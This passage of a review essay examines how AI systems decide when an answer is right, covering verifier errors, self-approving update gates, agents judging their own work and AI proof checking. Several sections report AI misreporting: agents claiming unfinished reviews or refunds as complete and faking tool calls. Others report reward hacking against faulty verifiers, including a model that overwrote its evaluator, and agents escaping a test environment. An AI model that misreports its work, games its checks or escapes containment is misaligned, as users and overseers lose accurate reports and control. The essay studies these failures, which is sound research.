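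In the last row, the search finds an answer whenever one exists, provided the proposer eventually tries every possible candidate. A better proposer finds more answers within a given budget, which matters a great deal in practice. But the proof assumes only that a program can compute the proposer's candidates, so it applies equally to a program that lists all strings in order and to the best language model. A system can also be wrong on infinitely many problems without being wrong on most problems, and it could still be right on every one that a mathematician ever gives it.

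One way to reduce the uncertainty is to look for a proof and a disproof at the same time. OpenAI did this with the Navier–Stokes problem by asking some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. If either a statement or its negation has a proof, a pair of complete searches, one for each, will eventually find it. The searches run forever if neither has a proof, and Kurt Gödel showed that such statements exist in any consistent theory of the usual kind.

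Kang and Kim point out that giving up too early does mathematicians little harm, because few of them treat a failed search as evidence that a statement is unprovable. In computer security, people do rely on failed searches. When a team tests a system, finds no way to break in and puts it to use, it is acting as if no way in exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment by combining weaknesses that OpenAI's earlier tests of it had missed. A team can sometimes prove that a particular system is safe by finding a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves and that rules out a breach. Such a proof covers infinitely many cases without checking each one.

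### Settling on the right answer without knowing it

A system can also report a provisional answer while it searches. It starts with "no" and changes to "yes" if the verifier accepts a candidate. If the proposer eventually tries every candidate, the system ends up with the right answer to every problem and changes its answer at most once. But when the right answer is "no", the system never has grounds to declare it final.

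Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam both studied procedures like this in the 1960s. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) considered a decision procedure that may change its answer any finite number of times, with only the last answer counting. Theorists now say that such a procedure decides, or learns, in the limit. As the example shows, it can decide some undecidable classes in this sense, including the provable statements.

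A system that eventually settles on the right answer to every problem in an undecidable class can't also reliably recognize when its answer is final. If it could, it could run until that point, report the answer and stop, which would decide the class. A guarantee that a process will settle on the right answer is therefore much weaker than a stopping rule. Kang and Kim, in their own framework, call a machine a "lucky guesser" if it converges on the truth but has no proof that it does.

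Likewise, in the ages problem, only the rest of the chain showed that the model had settled on 109. The comparison is loose because chains of thought are finite and nothing guarantees that they settle on the correct answer.

### Programs that approve their own updates

The same limits apply to an AI system that proposes changes to its own code and has an automated gate to accept or reject them. In the simplest case in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), a program is good if it outputs 1 on a fixed input and bad if it outputs anything else or never stops. In this case, no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every improvement and nothing else.

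To see why, suppose the current program outputs 0, so any program that outputs 1 would be an improvement. Now consider a candidate program that runs a copy of the gate on its own code. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has missed an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

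Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a classical theorem about programs. They extend it to an easier task, in which the gate only has to return one improvement if the proposals include any, rather than judge every candidate. That task is also impossible, even if the gate can read the code that generates the proposals. Letting the gate decide randomly, with a limited error rate, doesn't help either. Hiding the gate's code may prevent anyone from building the bad candidate, but that candidate still exists.

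A gate can still be sound, either by rejecting everything or, more usefully, by accepting a change only if it comes with a checked proof that the new program is better. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that requires such proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a candidate is better requires proving that the current program fails, and if that program fails by running forever, there may be no proof that it does.

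Soundness is still worth having when a gate makes many decisions, because even rare errors add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares a sound verifier with a statistical classifier over a million updates. If the classifier's false-acceptance probabilities must sum to at most 1 over the whole run, it can accept only about 87 good updates, while the verifier accepts about 500,000. The comparison assumes that safe and unsafe updates look similar to the classifier and that the verifier can prove about half of the good ones safe.

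Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by setting limits in advance on how many proposals to try, how long each may take to generate and how long each program may run in testing. The gate can then test every proposal. The self-referring candidate no longer works because it runs the gate, which takes longer than a test allows, so it scores 0. But the guarantees now apply only to the score within the time limit.

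That score can rise while the program gets worse. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates, shown here for ten tasks, in which each new program solves one more task within the limit. Each update changes two slow but correct solutions, making one fast and the other wrong.

| Updates accepted | Right within the limit (measured score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | All right answers (true score) |
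|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate makes no error by its own standard, since every update does raise the measured score. The decline involves no deception by the programs. As with a Lean proof of the wrong statement, the check is sound but tests something other than what people wanted. Occasionally testing the programs with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The chain is an artificial example, so it shows that this decline can happen but not how often it does.

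### Ordinary questions

Undecidability concerns a single procedure that has to handle infinitely many problems, so it does little to explain why models have trouble stopping on everyday questions. A question with five options has only five candidate answers, and anyone with a sound verifier could check them all.

Most ordinary questions have no such verifier. Kang and Kim observe that a proof's validity depends only on mathematical definitions, but the truth of a factual claim, such as the date a bridge opened, depends on the world, so no program can check it by calculation. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find that training on a model's own output works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and deteriorates where they can't.

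The difference between finding something and failing to find it does carry over. A model that finds a real mistake in its answer can point to the faulty step. If it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough and reliable the search was. In principle the search could be complete, because an answer has a finite number of steps. Kang and Kim make a similar point about computers, which have finite memory and so a finite number of possible states, though far too many to check in practice.

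Even when a question has an exact check, someone has to state the question correctly. In the ages problem, a short program can confirm that 63 and 99 are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and that Allen will be 109 in ten years. If the person or model that writes the program leaves out the ten years, the check will accept 99 as the answer.

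## What happens when the verifier is sometimes wrong?

Most verifiers in use accept some wrong answers. A system can still stop at the first answer such a verifier accepts, but allowing more attempts doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

### The accuracy of the first accepted answer

Suppose each attempt at a question has the same probability p of being correct, and the verifier accepts correct answers at rate s and wrong ones at rate f, its false-acceptance rate. On any attempt, the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability ps and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it rejects the attempt, and the system is back where it started. So whenever the first acceptance comes:

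accuracy of the first accepted answer = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

Under the formula, the expected share of accepted answers that are correct doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Take a verifier that accepts every correct answer (s = 1) and a tenth of the wrong ones (f = 0.1). If p is 0.2, then 1,000 attempts include about 200 correct answers and 800 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts 80 of the wrong ones. So 200 of the 280 accepted answers are correct, or 71%. If p is 0.02, the verifier accepts 20 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, so only 17% are correct.

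The verifier's errors matter most on hard questions, because wrong attempts far outnumber right ones. When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that it is right are multiplied by s ÷ f, which is 10 here, however hard the question is. That turns odds of 1 to 4 into 10 to 4, but odds of 1 to 49 only into 10 to 49.

| Chance that the first accepted answer is right (s = 1) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
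|---|---|---|---|
| Half of attempts correct | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 5 correct | 71% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 50 correct | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 correct | 1% | 9% | 50% |

With a sound verifier, a proposer that is right once in 1,000 attempts almost certainly succeeds within 5,000. If the verifier accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, the same proposer's first accepted answer is right only half the time.

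More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the chance of returning a right answer equals the formula above multiplied by the chance of any acceptance. With p = 0.02 and f = 0.1, a limit of ten attempts gives a right answer 12% of the time, a wrong one 59% of the time and no answer otherwise. Raising the limit to 50 gives a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 83% of the time, so the extra attempts mostly replace "no answer" with a wrong answer.

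Iyengar also proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most f times the number of attempts. With f = 0.1% and ten attempts, the reduction is at most one percentage point, so in a short search, a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers is almost as good as one that never does.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave the first full account of this ceiling. They used the HumanEval and MBPP programming problems, with the original unit tests as the verifier, and counted a program as correct only if it also passed a much larger set of tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this error because they used only whole numbers.

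The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This limits what repeated sampling can achieve. If a weaker model's accepted programs are right less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, no number of attempts will let the weaker model catch up. This was true of several models. Poor tests on particular problems caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analysed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

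Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty, and did not penalize computation. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. When it was low, the Code Llama models could use many more attempts, so the right limit depends on the model as well as on the harm a faulty program would do.

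Later attempts do worse because problems differ in difficulty. For a given problem, the formula gives the same accuracy whichever attempt is accepted, but easy problems end within an attempt or two, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the formula, an accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy problem and 37% of the time on a hard one. The table is calculated from these figures.

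| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Going from two attempts to no limit adds about 7 right answers and 11 wrong ones per 100 problems. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If a wrong answer does twice that much harm, one attempt is best.

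A wrong acceptance can occasionally be useful when many questions share one budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) studies a method that keeps working on a question until an answer passes the verifier. It finds that, at intermediate budgets, false acceptances raise the number of questions the method solves correctly, because they end hopeless searches early and leave more attempts for other questions. This measure treats a wrong answer as no worse than a blank.

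### Error rates that depend on the model

Weaker models' wrong programs are less likely to pass the tests. Iyengar measured f directly, as the share of wrong programs that HumanEval's tests accept, and found that it rises with capability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result by Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls as capability rises.

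Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a weak model is right on 10% of attempts and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs. Then 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right on 85% of attempts and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, only 5% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are presumably subtler. A false-acceptance rate measured on an older model may therefore be far too low for a newer one.

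An operator can correct for this by adjusting the threshold if the verifier gives scores, but not if it only passes or fails answers. Iyengar found that wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one for 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19.

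Adding judges doesn't necessarily help either. Two independent checks would multiply the odds by s ÷ f twice, but language models tend to accept the same wrong answers. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority vote of nine raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so s ÷ f fell slightly. On GPQA, however, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate at 64 attempts by 4.8 points.

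How strict a verifier should be depends on how many attempts remain. In Iyengar's test on real software faults, a model that judged each repair lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt, because it rejected correct repairs and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better.

### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

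A mathematics grader that compares final answers with a key can't accept a wrong answer, but it can accept a bad solution that reaches the right one. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind answers that an automatic grader had marked correct. They counted a solution as a false positive if it contained a serious error or left out essential steps. For example, Llama-3.1-70B gave the correct answer to an AIME problem without any intermediate calculation.

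Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples by both measures, but the gap between them persisted. It was wider on harder problems, and wider for general models than for models trained on mathematics. It was also wider for coverage than for the accuracy of answers a reward model selected, since coverage requires only one lucky match. The near-complete coverage that Brown and colleagues measured on competition mathematics may therefore overstate how many of those problems the model can properly solve.

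How much this matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who needs Allen's age can use 109 even if the reasoning skips a step, but a student or a mathematician may need the reasoning too. Wang and colleagues count missing steps as errors, so some of the solutions they count as flawed may have been sound but badly explained. They did not test models that write long chains of thought.

### When the generator learns from the verdicts

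The formula assumes that p and f are the same for every attempt. In many systems, though, the generator receives the verifier's reasons for rejecting an attempt and uses them to change the next one. Hegazy and colleagues point out that a verifier can be reliable on isolated answers and still accumulate false acceptances in such a loop, because the generator can search for the verifier's weaknesses.

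Suppose a set of tests misses one kind of mistake, and 1% of a model's wrong programs contain only that kind. If the model never solves the problem and ignores the test results, it has about a 6% chance of getting a wrong program accepted within six attempts. Suppose instead that the results guide it toward programs that pass more tests, so the chance of a false acceptance doubles after each rejection. That chance reaches 32% on the sixth attempt, and the chance of at least one false acceptance by then is 51%. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to cheat. For example, it may write a special case for an input after a failed test shows the expected output.

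Feedback can also raise p, as it did when Lee and colleagues told models which criteria they had failed, so an adaptive search may still do better than independent attempts. But the measured 1% no longer describes the risk, so false acceptances have to be counted over complete runs of the loop. Hegazy and colleagues' method for controlling false acceptances also uses complete runs.

Training against a verifier is a much longer search of the same kind. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that repeated rewards are enough to lead a model to an error in the verifier, even if the model never sees the verifier's code. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours wrong answers that the verifier accepts over correct ones, even though both earn the same reward.

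The damage depends on whether the model can find the flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty verifiers, describes a false acceptance triggered by the word "python" that cut a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening an answer with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such harm, because the model never learned to exploit it. In another experiment in the review, a model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

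Errors that the verifier accepts can also spread when a system builds on its earlier results. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of AI-driven discovery, shows that keeping these wrong results can lead the generator to repeat the same errors.

### Verifiers for agents that use a computer

An agent that books a table or fills in a form needs a way to decide when it has finished. A common design has another model look at the screenshots and approve or reject the work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared two standard verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with human judgments of whether web tasks had succeeded. On the paper's own set of 140 runs, WebVoyager accepted 45% of the failures and WebJudge accepted 22%. Both did worse on 106 runs labelled by outside annotators. The last column of the table applies the first-acceptance formula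 to an agent that succeeds on 20% of independent attempts.

| Verifier, on the 106 runs | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | First accepted run is a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, with GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 27% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 35% |
| WebVoyager, with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 42% |
| WebJudge, with GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 41% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 68% |

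Restarting until the WebVoyager verifier approves would barely improve on the agent's original 20% success rate. A newer model helps, but Rosset and colleagues gained more by redesigning the verifier. Their Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria before it sees the agent's work, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each one. It rejects almost a third of real successes, which is acceptable if the agent can safely try again, but retrying is less safe once the agent has paid for something.

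The Universal Verifier's false-acceptance rate was only 1% on the first set, but Rosset and colleagues had used that set to develop it, so 8% is the fairer estimate. The human labels aren't perfect either. When the outside annotators saw the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure.

These errors also affect published scores. WebVoyager's own verifier gives GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6% on that benchmark, and the Universal Verifier gives it 71.0%. The true rate could lie between the two, given how many real successes the stricter verifier rejects.

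### Agents that report unfinished work as complete

Many agents decide for themselves when to stop, and like any verifier, they are sometimes wrong about whether they succeeded. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three agents wrote code to control a robot arm and then reported whether they had succeeded. They claimed success on 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. About 95% of all the first agent's claims of success were true, compared with about 73% for each of the other two.

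Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined nearly 10,000 simulated customer-service conversations with models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the agent said it had completed an action, such as a refund, but the database had no record of it. The agents succeeded on most tasks, so if they reported every real success, only about one in nine of their reported successes would be false. For an agent that succeeded on only 20% of tasks and misreported its failures at the same 45% rate, nearly two thirds would be false.

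On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. An independent check may therefore prevent most false claims, although Advani cautions that a single domain can't establish the cause.

A long task gives an agent more opportunity to stop early. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of documents or code that fit in their context windows. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%.

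| Model | Runs that read every file | Incomplete runs that claimed a complete review | Incomplete runs that didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates are too high to represent agent work in general.

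They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, since a grader that reads only the final message can't tell finished work from a claim that it is finished. Their experiment doesn't test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model. Agents may also fake the evidence a grader would inspect. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026, in which at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

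False reports are common in ordinary use too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. That figure includes every kind of claim about the work. In a separate group of claims that agents withdrew when users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent said its change ensured the database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because all the instructions began with a comment, which caused the new code to skip them.

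A second model can miss such failures if it relies on the agent's account. Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found them only slightly better than chance at separating false successes from real ones. They scored conversations higher when they ended in confident language, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

Newer models do better when they can search the full record of the work. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions and their results. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with about 80% for simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims. Such a detector can show that an agent never ran the tests it mentions. If the agent did run them and they passed, the detector still has to judge whether they covered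 what the user asked for.

Agents also make the opposite mistake. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move through simulated spaces, InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, usually continuing to move instead.

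## Can a model act as its own verifier?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. If that holds for language models, a model could review its own work and stop when it finds nothing wrong, without an outside verifier. In 2023, models mostly failed at this when researchers simply asked them to review their answers. Researchers have since trained models to judge their answers, or separated the judging from the writing.

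### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose a question states that 27 increased by twice a number is 39, and a model answers 6. It can check this by solving the equation again and comparing results, or by substituting 6 for the number and confirming that 27 plus 12 is 39. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that existing models tended to solve the problem again. This is as hard as the first attempt, and a model that misread the question will probably misread it again. Substitution is shorter and can expose mistakes that a second attempt would repeat, so Ma and colleagues trained their models on checks of this kind in *S2R*, a method for teaching small models to check and revise.

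The generation-verification gap, the difference between coverage and accuracy, measures how much a model loses by judging its answers poorly. In *SVR*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model revise its answers to GSM8K word problems for ten rounds. At least one round gave the right answer on 92.5% of the questions, but the tenth round was right on only 73.6%. A model that always recognized its own right answers would have closed this 19-point gap.

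A model's rejections of its own answers can be reliable even when its approval is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, a 2026 paper on training with incomplete checks, a model judged its own answers to olympiad problems. The answers it rejected were nearly always wrong, but it rejected only 9–13% of the wrong ones. If half of the model's attempts are right, the first answer it accepts will be right only about 53% of the time.

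Checking loses its advantage when the cause of a mistake also keeps the model from detecting it. If a model treats a theorem as unconditional, it may apply the theorem where it doesn't hold and then approve that step when it reviews the proof. Missing knowledge has the same effect, as in the example of the bridge's opening date.

### A model that grades its own proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are a hard test of self-verification, because they often have no final number to compare with an answer key and Lean can't check them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such proofs and grade them itself. They first trained a separate verifier. Mathematicians scored a set of machine-written contest proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof and then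 a score, and it earned more reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses too, and used these ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

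They then trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When they asked for a proof and an assessment of it in one response, the generator tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they made the assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × score of the self-assessment

The self-assessment scores well if it gives the proof the same score as the verifier does and the flaws it lists are real. A fatally flawed proof earns a reward of up to 0.24 if the self-assessment reports the flaw, and 0 if it gives the proof full marks. A perfect proof earns 1 if the self-assessment also gives it full marks. The generator therefore gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for omitting it, and the highest for fixing it.

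At inference time, the generator writes a proof and assesses it, receives both the proof and the assessment in a new prompt, and revises. It stops when it gives its proof a perfect score or reaches a limit on attempts. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 32 independent runs per problem. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as they raised the limit from one attempt to eight. Picking the run with the highest self-assigned score for each problem gave much better proofs than the average run.

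The final version of the same verifier assigned the grades in this experiment. The generator had learned to write proofs that the verifier accepts and to predict its scores, so a flawed proof would count as a success if the verifier missed the flaw. The results show that a model can learn to apply a verifier's standard to its own work, but not how often that standard is wrong.

In a much larger search, the final generator also did all the verification, and human experts graded the results. The model began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. In each round it took the 64 best proofs and wrote eight revisions of each, each responding to a different analysis. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. The experts judged that it fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.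 Its proofs of the fully solved problems had all passed the 64 checks, and on the other problems it typically identified the real flaws. This is good evidence that the model's judgment was useful on contest problems, but it doesn't measure how much each extra round of revision added.

### Aletheia and the option of no answer

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini models, has three parts that work in ordinary language. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier reviews it, and a Reviser repairs it, and the cycle repeats until the Verifier approves or the attempts reach a preset limit. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that a model finds flaws it missed while writing a solution if it reviews the solution separately from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that it may miss them at first because training rewards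 bluffing, or because a long chain of thought makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is, but they have not established which explanation is right.

Aletheia can also return no solution. On 30 olympiad-style problems, it answered 29 and scored 96% on those 29. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of those right. Feng and colleagues argue that many researchers would accept fewer answers if they were more reliable, because experts have little time to check answers.

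Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *First Proof*. In February of that year, they released ten questions from their own research and withheld the solutions for about a week. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent on different Gemini models, with no human help in producing the proofs. They then asked mathematicians, some partly affiliated with Google, to judge the results.

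| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

The experts accepted eight of the 12 proofs that Aletheia returned, rejected three and disagreed about one. The headline result of six problems solved out of ten counts only the better version for each problem, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose it. Choosing a version at random for each problem would have given 4.5 correct proofs on average, counting the disputed one as correct.

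In a second check, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reviewed all 12 proofs as a journal referee would. It removed one attempt at problem 3. It judged version A's proof of problem 7 fixable and revised it, but the revised proof was still critically flawed. It passed the other two faulty proofs unchanged.

The faulty proof of problem 7 used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space, without the finiteness conditions it requires. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a 2026 study of AI proof checkers, GPT-5.4 has trouble refuting this proof because counterexamples are hard to find online and aren't part of the model's knowledge. To test the checker fairly, the researchers removed a second, dependent argument and stated a convention that specialists take for granted. Problem 7 also took Aletheia by far the most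 computation, partly because its proofs needed more rounds to pass the Verifier. One of the two proofs that eventually passed was wrong. Repeated attempts against an imperfect verifier can produce this result, but a single case can't establish the cause.

On problem 8, the experts agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether the sketchier steps needed more detail. The model also had trouble with citations. After it was trained to use web search, it rarely invented papers, but it still cited real ones for results they don't contain.

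### What people added at First Proof

OpenAI attempted all ten problems with an unreleased model that was still in training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented. Staff also passed material between this model and ChatGPT for verification. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts themselves.

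OpenAI at first thought its proof of problem 2 was probably correct, but concluded that it was wrong after the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. By 20 February it judged at least five of its ten proofs likely to be correct, those of problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, with several others still under review. Aletheia had returned no proof for problems 4 and 6, so the lack of an answer from Aletheia did not show that a problem was too hard for other models. But a reader of OpenAI's ten attempts had to work out which half to trust, while four or five of the six proofs from each version of Aletheia were acceptable.

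In June, the organizers ran a stricter second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, and at least two referees graded each solution without knowing which system wrote it. On seven problems, at least one system's solution passed with at most minor revisions. This is coverage across four systems, so a user would still have needed a referee to find the good solution. The referees often found that solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A model that checks such a proof line by line could approve the many careful steps and miss a gap in a hard one.

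Models have since proved much harder theorems, but their own reviews still miss errors in ordinary-language proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an early draft of a number theory proof that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked over twelve rounds without finding an error. A different procedure, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one.

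### A stricter reviewer

That procedure is OSVerify, from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It is designed for problems where correct proofs are rare and people make the final judgment. It is meant to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of correct ones, such as 5%. Unlike a sound verifier, it is allowed to let wrong proofs through, because an expert will read whatever passes, but a correct proof that it rejects may be lost for good.

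One way to verify a proof is to ask a model for many verdicts and reject the proof if enough of them are negative. Nie and colleagues found that the benefit of adding more verdicts levels off, since they don't help with an error that the model almost always misses.

OSVerify instead splits verification between an error proposer and an error validator. The proposer repeatedly divides the proof in two and looks for possible errors in the whole and in every piece. The validator then judges separately whether each suspected error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if it finds one serious error. Judging a named error was much easier than judging a whole proof. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rated a wrong proof as more suspect than a right one 68% of the time, but it picked out a serious error over a harmless or imaginary one 90% of the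 time.

The table shows the share of wrong proofs rejected when the system may reject at most 5% of correct ones. The last column applies the rates for First Proof to a made-up case in which one proof in 20 is correct.

| Method, with gpt-oss-120b | Putnam problems | First Proof problems | Proofs an expert reads per correct one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| Vote over 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 35.9% | 13.8 |
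| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 62.3% | 8.5 |

OSVerify would halve the expert's reading, but it would be a poor stopping rule in this example, because only about one in nine of the proofs it accepted would be correct. Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, so stronger models should do better. The First Proof set also has only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allows one false rejection. In practice, someone would have to set the threshold using proofs already known to be right or wrong.

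With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, according to Liu, and the main conclusions still held after revision. These cases show that OSVerify can catch errors that other reviews miss, but because Liu helped develop it and selected the cases, they don't show how often it misses errors.

### Teaching small models to check and revise

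When questions have a single final answer, researchers can use an answer key to train a model to check its own work. Ma and colleagues first gave their models worked examples in which the model checks each solution, tries again if the solution is wrong, and stops when one passes. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the correct answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500 after training on about 3,100 examples, and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning. Most of this gain probably didn't come from learning to check, because the same model reached 80.2% after training on an equal number of ordinary long chains of thought, and the developer's instruction-tuned version scores 83.2%. Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect on revision. It raised the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected from 6.5% to 13.6%, and lowered the share of right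 ones that it spoiled from 2.0% to 1.0%. The model still accepted about 30% of wrong answers.

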